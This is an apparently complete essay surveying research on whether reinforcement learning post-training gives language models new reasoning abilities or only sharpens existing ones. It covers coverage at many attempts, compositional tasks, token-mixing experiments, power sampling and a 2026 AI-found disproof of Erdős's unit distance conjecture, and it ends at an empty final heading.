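Whether a rare success is evidence of ability depends largely on how often blind guessing would succeed. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts, and a model's success at that rate is no evidence of ability by itself. For a program that has to pass many tests, the same rate is far above chance, and the model must have got a good deal right to produce even one success.

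It also matters whether anyone can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a set of tests can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Without tests, the programmer can't tell which attempt works, so the model becomes useful only when training makes it reliable.

If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, though, that seems frequent enough to credit it with the solution. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues suggest that training might find a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, given millions of samples, but would be very unlikely to find one at one in 10 billion. They also give an example of an ability that only seemed new. The developers of AceReason had named four AIME problems that their model solved within 64 attempts and its starting model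 did not. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, it solved three of them within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120, with reasoning that they judged correct.

A model that fails a problem in every attempt might still solve it with more attempts. According to *The Invisible Leash*, no success in 8,192 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,700 (at 95 per cent confidence).

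Wang and colleagues require a much higher success rate before they count a problem as solvable. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model's success rate is below 2.3 per cent, and as solvable if it is at least 12.5 per cent. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, its success rate is 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the success rate becomes 17 per cent, and they call this a new capability. But the base model already had a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would say that it already had the capability. In this example the two groups agree about what happened and disagree only about whether to call it a new capability.

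The disagreement becomes more than verbal when problems have more steps. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. Training has added no new step, but it has brought the solution within practical reach. Sharpening existing abilities can therefore also produce a new one. Wang and colleagues report gains of this sort on artificial algebra problems of up to five steps.

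### From small models to the largest

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In slides for a later talk, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion parameters and, in a preliminary test, in Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral that they describe as near the frontier. They do not claim that reinforcement learning can never go further, and they acknowledge that larger models and more training data could change the result.

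GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, whatever the model's size, but the number of such problems may well change with scale. A larger base model gets more of the individual reasoning steps right, so it sometimes solves more of the long problems and can learn from them. The leading companies can also train for longer and on more varied tasks than the academic teams whose models Yue and colleagues tested. ProRL's gains on puzzles are a small sign that this makes a difference. I would be surprised if a few hundred training steps on one kind of problem were a good guide to what longer, more varied training can do.

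The distilled small models gained coverage by imitating R1, which owed much of its reasoning to reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base. This result doesn't show whether V3-Base could already have produced R1's solutions in a feasible number of attempts, or whether reinforcement learning made that possible. Finding out requires tests on the larger models. V3-Base and R1-Zero are both public, and Yue and colleagues wrote on their project page that they were comparing the two.

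Existing benchmarks leave little room for such tests. The 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solves all 30 problems of AIME 2025 within 4,096 attempts, so no further training could show a gain there. Problems that no person has solved would leave enough room, but researchers would have to run the base model on the same problem thousands of times to find out what training contributed to a solution, and the companies with the strongest models do not release their base models.

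## Tests on tasks the untrained model always fails

Results on competition mathematics are hard to interpret because outsiders seldom know what text a base model was trained on, and a short numerical answer can be right by luck. Several groups have therefore invented new tasks. If a task's rules did not exist before the experiment, the training text can't contain its solutions. Researchers can also make the problems so hard that the model almost never succeeds before reinforcement learning, whereas Yue and colleagues used benchmarks on which base models sometimes succeeded.

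### Combining functions learned one at a time

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so it turns "aabbc" into "abc", and func_15 puts brackets around every character. The model has to predict the output without running any code. For func_15(func_16("aabbc")), it must apply func_16 first and pass the result to func_15, which gives «a»«b»«c».

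Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first learned the functions individually. It solved problems with their code in the prompt, and the researchers kept the correct solutions. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to remember what a function such as func_16 does. Next, the researchers split the functions into two sets, trained the model with reinforcement learning on combinations from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other, so memorising particular pairs would not have helped.

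Training used at most two nested functions, but the model also improved on deeper problems. Accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent with three functions, and from 1 to 15 per cent with four. Another copy of the model, trained only on single functions, reached about 90 per cent on those but stayed below 25 per cent on pairs and near zero on anything deeper. If accuracy on single functions were all that mattered, this copy would solve problems with three functions 0.9³ = 73 per cent of the time, so it must have lacked something else that nested problems require.

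To find out what the model had learned, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sort its answers to three-function problems. Before practice on pairs of functions, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers, typically explaining only one function. In most of the rest, it misread the structure. After practice, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function. It had learned to work from the innermost function outwards, passing each result to the next.

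This may be less of an achievement than it sounds. Llama-3.1 was trained on a lot of code and could probably follow nested functions before the experiment. Fine-tuning then gave it 116,000 problems with exactly one function each, which may well have trained it to process only one. In that case, reinforcement learning partly restored a habit that fine-tuning had suppressed. The experiment still shows that rewarding final answers was enough to produce the habit and extend it to nesting depths the model had not practised.

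The comparison with supervised training also supports only a narrow conclusion. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, which is essentially STaR. Accuracy on three functions rose by less than one percentage point, which is surprising because STaR's update closely resembles reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning also lowered the probability of failed attempts, and it drew fresh attempts after every small batch, while the retraining collected a large set each time. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

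Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer an explanation from a similar comparison where they could check every step a model took. Retraining on successes left the model with many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable steps. Neither experiment rules out teaching a model to combine skills through examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report nearly the opposite for a program-writing task. Supervised training on a handful of well-chosen examples was enough to teach the ability, provided no shortcut could solve them, and reinforcement learning maintained it without extending it to greater depths.

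Yuan and colleagues also counted successes over many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as it does on ordinary benchmarks. With five functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. They acknowledge that the gap would eventually close if the starting model had any chance of success on these problems, though a thousand attempts is already more than most people would pay for.

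The habit carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the two-number version, and it solved about 17 per cent of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning that included nested functions raised it to 35 per cent, although neither used any Countdown problems. A model that had practised nesting but had never learned the two-number version failed completely.

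In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model directly on Countdown and tracked the shape of each solution. The model then solved problems with more numbers than it had practised on, and used arrangements of operations absent from the training problems. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) earlier than lopsided ones such as a − (b / (c + d)), which remained fragile. The shape should matter less if the model were only getting better at long answers in general.

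### When accuracy on each step is the bottleneck

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained models on single steps. They invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining two elements. In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each element is a move forwards or backwards. FWD(ad) is 3 steps forwards and BACK(ef) is 33 steps back, so combining them gives BACK(ec), which is 30 steps back. They trained Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters for 100 steps of GRPO, using only problems with one such operation, and then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

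A base model failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6 per cent of these met Wang and colleagues' threshold for a solvable problem, which is an average of at least one success in eight attempts. The mean success rate on the problems that met the threshold was 60 per cent, far too high for bad luck in the first test to explain the earlier failures.

This happens because small improvements in each step multiply, as explained earlier for problems with many steps. The table shows the chance of getting every step right.

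| Steps | Each step right 60% of the time | Each step right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 24 | about 1 in 210,000 | 29% |

On an eight-step task, the less accurate model almost always fails on a single attempt. But in 64 attempts it has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, the same as the better model's chance in one attempt. On a 24-step task, making more attempts is no longer a practical substitute for getting each step right more often.

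For the trained models, multiplying the accuracies on a problem's individual steps predicted accuracy on the whole problem well, which supports this account. The correlations were between 0.69 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost little.

Practice on single steps was enough here but not with the string functions, probably because the models could already work through a chain of operations and needed only to stop making mistakes in it. Yuan's model handled single functions well but did not recognise that it had to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) had earlier found much the same problem in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases failed when a solution needed two of them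 together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

### Finding a first success

All these models had some successes to learn from in training. Without any, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but even a low success rate changes this considerably. For a group of G attempts with success rate p, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

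1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.8 per cent if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, and 57 per cent if it succeeds once in ten. A little help at the start can therefore make a problem usable for training.

Cai and colleagues helped the model with worked solutions. They gave it 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. Then they picked problems near the limit of what it could solve, some solved only after dozens of attempts and some not at all, and had a teacher model write solutions with a check halfway through and a second approach. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, using only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round.

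This method, as reported earlier, raised average coverage on mathematics benchmarks where standard RLVR did not. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, the trained model solved 226. But it failed in 38 cases that the base model had solved, so the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350. Results also varied considerably around the averages. Standard RLVR reduced Llama's coverage on all three benchmarks, and adding the teacher turned two of those losses into gains. But for Qwen3-8B, standard RLVR alone tripled coverage on AIME 2025, from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly more than the version with a teacher achieved.

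There are two reasons for caution. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage by itself, and Cai and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on those solutions alone. The starting scores are also oddly low. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 solved 15 per cent of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50 per cent. A reasoning model should do much better, so many of its attempts may have reached the length limit or ended in the wrong format. Part of the gain could then come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly.

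Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit instead of a teacher. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, and the factory's parts read a mark off the front of the tape or paint one on the end. The researchers turned the factories into short programs in a new language, which they explained in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and rejects all others.

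Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in this family. Those 12,800 failures would put its average success rate below about one in 4,000. When Sun and colleagues ran GRPO with a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model made no progress.

They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. If one program sorts 14 robots out of 20 correctly and another sorts 9, GRPO can compare them even though both are wrong. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. A likely reason is that partial credit also rewards crude solutions, such as a program that accepts every robot and is therefore right about all the robots it should accept.

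The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps. After that it rose sharply, and by the end the model solved nearly every puzzle in the family. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, which is when a network suddenly begins to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise can come from a sudden insight, but it can also come from the gradual strengthening of one method, because learning speeds up as successes become more common. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the model gets a success to learn from about once every 13 steps. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it gets nearly eight per step. To tell which happened, one would have to read the programs from the flat stretch and see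 whether the eventual method was already in them.

Partial credit failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with certain kinds of puzzle. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for finding a sequence on the tape, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

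### Old parts in new combinations

In all these experiments, the model had the parts before reinforcement learning began. Yuan's model knew each function, and the Manufactoria prompt listed every component of a factory. The models could still have produced something new by combining those parts, just as mathematicians create new proofs from permitted steps and chess players devise new plans from legal moves.

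Counting every longer calculation as a new skill would be just as misleading. Somebody who can add three numbers and then learns to add ten without mistakes has become more careful, which is roughly what happened in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A better sign of a new skill is a procedure that the model did not use before and can apply to unfamiliar cases.

The experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues comes closest to showing this. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything in its training data. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model first became more reliable at single replacements, then began to merge them, doing several successive replacements in one step or handling independent ones together. For example, if the rules turn A into B and B into C, the model might write C directly. It began to use these merged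 steps regularly, and solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The researchers found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model produced valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The merged steps also worked with different variables, and on a type of problem for which training had never required them.

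Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for new strategies but found none. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic on eleven relabelled numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the operations from last to first. One copy of the model was trained only on solutions that worked forwards, a second only on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the first copy levelled off at about 60 per cent accuracy and the second at about 50. The third learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95 per cent. Neither of the first two discovered the method it was missing, although using it would have raised its reward considerably.

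These two findings can be reconciled. Merging two replacements is a small change to something the model already does, and each merged step can be useful by itself. Switching from forwards to backwards means reorganising the entire solution, and a partial switch gets no reward. Training by trial and reward should therefore find the first kind of change much more easily. But the second experiment used a small model and runs of at most 1,000 steps, so it can't rule out such a switch in larger models or longer runs.

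In *DELTA*, Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. On several kinds of problem that combined two features it had only practised separately, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent, compared with almost none before training. This is much better than *OMEGA*'s results in mathematics, perhaps because a programmer can often combine two features by putting their code side by side. The model still scored near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as those where the balls' starting positions make them repeat the same path forever. *OMEGA* also reports scores near zero in most settings that require a new strategy.

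The help that people gave also limits what these experiments can show about harder problems. Yuan's model had to practise on pairs of functions before it could manage three. Sun's needed tests that could distinguish a bad program from a slightly better one, and Cai's needed another model that could already write solutions. Nobody can supply a worked solution to an unsolved problem, and it is often unclear which of two failed proofs is closer to working.

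Some of this help can be produced automatically. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to make harder problems by joining two existing ones, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent for one trained on the originals. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the teacher with a second model trained from the same starting point. This second model splits a hard problem into simpler questions, and it earns a reward if a solver given those questions gets the right answer at least once. When the main model fails most of its attempts at a problem, it tries again with the questions, then trains on its correct solutions with the questions removed.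 The questions serve as hints, like those in STaR, but they don't give away the answer. The method still requires problems with known answers, because the reward depends on checking the solver's answer.

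## Which words training changes, and how much of the gain they carry

Test scores show that a trained model succeeds more often, but not how its solutions differ from the base model's. Researchers can find out by giving the two models the same unfinished solution and comparing which token each would write next. The models usually agree. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the disagreements to measure which words account for the improvement.

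### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on competition mathematics, without showing it worked solutions first. They tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. After training, the model's attempts consistently begin with "Alright, I have this problem". On average, they are twice as long as before and contain "Wait" 5.7 times instead of 0.3.

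Any of these differences could be a cause of the higher accuracy or a side effect of it. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues had the two models write solutions together:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far, and each gives every possible next token a probability.
2. A program compares their first choices, meaning the token that each model rates as most likely.
3. If the first choices match, the program draws the next token from the base model's probabilities.
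4. If they differ, it writes the trained model's first choice.
5. The new token joins the text that both models read, and the process repeats.

The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, or roughly 250 per attempt. This mixture solved 18.4 per cent of the problems and closed 90.5 per cent of the gap between the base model and the trained one (95 per cent interval: 77 to 109). On the easier MATH-500 problems, the same procedure closed between 87 and 107 per cent of the gap for this model, a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model.

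One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions form two families, with 67 and 51 pairs. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, twice by adding 67 and 51 to get 118. One of the mixed attempts had also reached 118. At that point, the base model's first choice was a symbol that starts a new heading, and the trained model's was "Wait". The text that followed checked for pairs in both families, which turned up (0, 0) and led to the right answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check. On a harder problem about a rhombus, a "Wait" introduced a justified doubt about an assumption, but the text kept the assumption and ended in a wrong answer.

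The 90.5 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because much of it follows from the procedure. Suppose that wherever the two models have the same most probable token, the base model always wrote that token instead of drawing at random. Every token would then be the trained model's most probable one, and the mixture would copy the trained model's text exactly, however many tokens had to be replaced. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested essentially this version and reported perfect recovery as evidence that a few tokens account for the whole benefit, but this version guarantees perfect recovery. Zhang and colleagues do draw at random where the top tokens match, so their mixture could have failed, though only if those draws had done a lot of damage. The 4 per cent is more informative than the 90.5, and so are the tests that replace the trained model's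 tokens with something else.

### The opening word

All 1,920 mixed attempts began with "Alright", whereas the base model's first choice was usually "To" or "Assistant". Zhang and colleagues therefore tried forcing only that first word and having the base model generate the rest.

| How the solution was written | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
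| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word closed about a third of the gap, and the trained model's later tokens added another 5.2 points. Most of that later gain depends on which token the trained model ranks first. The procedure also writes a top-ranked token at each disagreement instead of drawing one at random, but the third row shows that this alone adds only 1.5 points.

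In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) traced an effect similar to that of "Alright" in Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training text is public. Starting its answers with a new paragraph and the word "Okay" raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42 to 78 per cent, slightly above the 75 per cent of its reinforcement-trained counterpart. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the machine-written chains of thought in a late stage of Olmo's training text. The researchers retrained an earlier version of the model on some of that text with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When this model began its answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model retrained on the unedited text.

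The base model apparently uses the opening word to infer what kind of document it is continuing, and some kinds contain much more careful reasoning than others. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's "Okay" opening from 14 to 65 per cent. This part of the gain involves almost no new thinking, since the model is imitating a style of text it had already read. The size of this part varies. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and later words mattered more on Zhang and colleagues' harder problems.

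### Why inserting "Wait" does not work

Zhang and colleagues also tried to imitate the later words with fixed rules. One rule wrote "Wait" whenever the base model was about to start a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Another inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. On the 36 problems that the base model could sometimes solve, attempts with at least one insertion succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for attempts without any. Writing "Wait" directly after "Alright" lowered overall accuracy to 0.26 per cent. The trained model writes "Wait" often and benefits, so the benefit must depend on where the word appears.

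Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reach a similar view by a different method. They sorted the sentences in trained models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds by what each sentence does, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's activations that makes it produce such sentences. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the trained model chose when to add a direction to the base model's activations and which one to add. This closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base and trained models on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but 11 per cent for four models that had learned by imitating R1. On the two reinforcement-trained models they checked, choosing the kind of sentence at random reduced the share of the gap closed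 from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitating a stronger model adds new ones. This fits the wider coverage that Yue and colleagues found in distilled models. It may not fully explain larger gains, because the largest reinforcement-trained model, with 32 billion parameters, recovered only 49 to 60 per cent on the two harder sets of problems.

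Zhang and colleagues' mixture must also borrow more than timing. They examined 38 successful attempts at problems that the base model had failed every time. Three-quarters of the changed tokens were ordinary wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and fewer than 3 per cent were openings, pauses or the start of words like "Re-examining". They suggest a direct test that keeps only the reflective words, at the places where the trained model would put them, but they haven't run it.

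### Few tokens, large effects

Disagreements cluster where the base model is unsure what to write. The usual measure of this is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is its probability. If one token is certain, H is 0. If two are equally likely, it is 0.69. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it across a million tokens of a reasoning model's working. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, mostly because they finished a word or a formula that was already under way. Only a fifth were above 0.67. The highest values belonged to words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the argument can go in several directions.

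The same researchers then trained models using only the top fifth of tokens in each update. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6 per cent when trained on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, but much worse when trained on only the other four-fifths. Most of the useful learning seems to happen at these forks.

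A changed token matters because the model continues from it. Zhang and colleagues' mixed attempts averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's, although the base model wrote 96 per cent of the tokens. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual steps by cutting a chain of thought off at successive points and having the model finish it 128 times from each. The chance of success often jumped within a few tokens, sometimes because of an insight, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical in x and y, and sometimes because of a step that looked trivial. A weak model given the first 20 per cent of a stronger model's chain could sometimes solve problems it had previously failed.

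A few small token changes can also undo the gain from training. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a base model's tokens into a trained 32-billion-parameter model's solutions. About 29 substitutions per attempt cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5 per cent to roughly the base model's 8 per cent, even though most of the substitutes looked reasonable to a reader.

Akgül and colleagues call this "selection, not capability learning", because the trained model's preferred token is nearly always among the base model's five most likely. I think that inference is too quick, because a solution can be out of practical reach even when no single choice in it is unlikely, as in the many-step problems discussed earlier. Training that makes each choice reliable can bring such a solution within reach. The pattern also has exceptions. Meng and colleagues studied two trained models.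 Where the stronger one disagreed markedly with its base model, about 5 per cent of its preferred tokens had a probability below 1 per cent in the base model, and they suspect that these rare cases matter.

### Sharpening the base model without training it

If training only makes a base model's likeliest solutions likelier still, a cleverer way of sampling might achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed one called power sampling. If the base model writes a complete text x with probability p(x), power sampling aims to write it with a probability proportional to

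p(x)^α

and Karan and Du set α to 4. A text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely tokens, but it sharpens each choice separately. Suppose a solution can begin with token A, which leads to one text with probability 0.4, or token B, which leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. B has a total probability of 0.6, and raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the fourth power makes the program choose B 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power, so it favours beginnings that lead to individually likely texts. A gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B gets 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so the program chooses A 84 per cent of the time.

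No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text, a program picks a random earlier point, and the model rewrites everything from there. The program then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favours the more probable one. They repeat these steps ten times per block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

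In the first results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 per cent on MATH500 with ordinary sampling, 74.8 with power sampling and 78.5 after GRPO. On the programming problems of HumanEval, which GRPO had not trained it for, it scored 57.3 with power sampling and 53.7 after GRPO. But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0, achieving more than three-quarters of the gain from power sampling.

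Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling from a base model at a lowered temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while the trained model scored 84.4. On AIME, it beat ordinary sampling on the 2025 problems and matched it, at 10.0 per cent, on those from the three earlier years. It also nearly doubled the share of attempts that ended without an answer or in repetition. That may be a weakness of the method, because once a text has begun to repeat, the model gives further repetition a high probability. The test conditions were also less favourable, since the same number of rewrites had to cover texts up to 2.7 times as long as Karan and Du allowed. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute the method's inefficiency to choosing rewriting points evenly instead of where the model is unsure. Zhang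 and colleagues tried a version restricted to places where the base and trained models were likely to differ, which scored 9.8 per cent.

Power sampling favours texts that are probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct. Its failure on AIME is evidence against the idea that the base model's confidence is enough to pick out good solutions to hard problems. It is not evidence against the broader sharpening view that the base model can already produce the solutions but a verifier, which favours correct texts, is needed to find them.

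### Accuracy without the loss of variety

Training makes a model's attempts more alike. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, comparing the first 300 characters, and the trained model only 3.2. The mixture produced 9.7. They then allowed up to 256 attempts per problem:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
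|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found for other models, but the mixture stays ahead of both. Its 6-point lead over the trained model is barely statistically significant, and its similar lead over the base model is not significant. Using the trained model for a random 92 per cent of whole attempts and the base model for the rest gave 61.5 per cent, so the benefit comes from combining the two models within an attempt. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed the same pattern, with 72.5 per cent for the mixture and 66.8 per cent for the trained model.

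The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require the loss of variety. The trained model's useful decisions work without the rest of its habits, and its own score at 256 attempts understates their value. The mixture is less attractive as a practical method because it runs two models for every token. When it gets half as many attempts to offset the extra computation, it solves 61.0 per cent, about the same as either model alone with 256. Its lead at 256 attempts also doesn't show that training created solutions the base model lacked, because the mixture is a third system with its own range of attempts.

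All these experiments concern mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues tested "Alright" and "Wait" on a single small model. Its trained version averaged 6,504 tokens per attempt under a limit of 8,192, so the limit probably cut off many of the longest attempts. Bachmann and colleagues note that current models regularly need 128,000 tokens for difficult mathematics. The share of tokens that matter may also grow with the size of the improvement. Meng and colleagues needed 38 borrowed tokens per attempt to raise a 32-billion-parameter base model from 8 to 25 per cent on AIME 2024, the level of one trained version. They needed 280 to match a better version, which scored 44 per cent.

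## The mathematical proofs of 2026

Nearly all the experiments so far used problems whose answers somebody already knew. On an open problem, a model can't have read the solution, although it may have read every idea the solution needs. Reasoning models solved several hundred open problems in 2026, some famous, and mathematicians have begun to work out which ideas in the proofs were new to them. The earliest problem whose proof they have examined this way is one that an OpenAI model solved in one shot in May, according to Quanta Magazine.

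### Points at distance one

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), so a grid point has 16 others at distance √65 from it: one step across and eight up, seven across and four down, and so on. Shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, and each point away from the edges has 16 neighbours at distance 1, for about 8n pairs in all. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways and gives about 16n. Larger grids leave room for larger numbers, and the count reaches

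n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for eighty years most specialists agreed.

OpenAI (2026) published a model's proof that he was wrong. For some fixed δ above 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that 0.014 works.

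The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the argument. Each number in these systems corresponds to a list of f complex numbers, and for some special numbers, every entry in the list has absolute value 1. The proof takes all the numbers whose entries all stay within a fixed size and plots only one entry from each list, so the points lie in a plane. Two numbers that differ by one of the special numbers are plotted exactly distance 1 apart.

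Suppose this collection has A^f points and each has about B^f neighbours at distance 1. There are then about (A · B)^f / 2 pairs, so for large f the exponent is close to

1 + log B / log A

If A and B stay fixed while f grows, the number of points rises without limit but the exponent stays the same distance above 1. With A = 1,000,000 and B = 2, the exponent would be about 1.05. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, it exceeds 1 by only 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. The hard part is finding number systems with ever larger f in which A and B stay fixed. The model got them from 1960s theorems about infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems, each containing the one before.

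### How much of the idea was new

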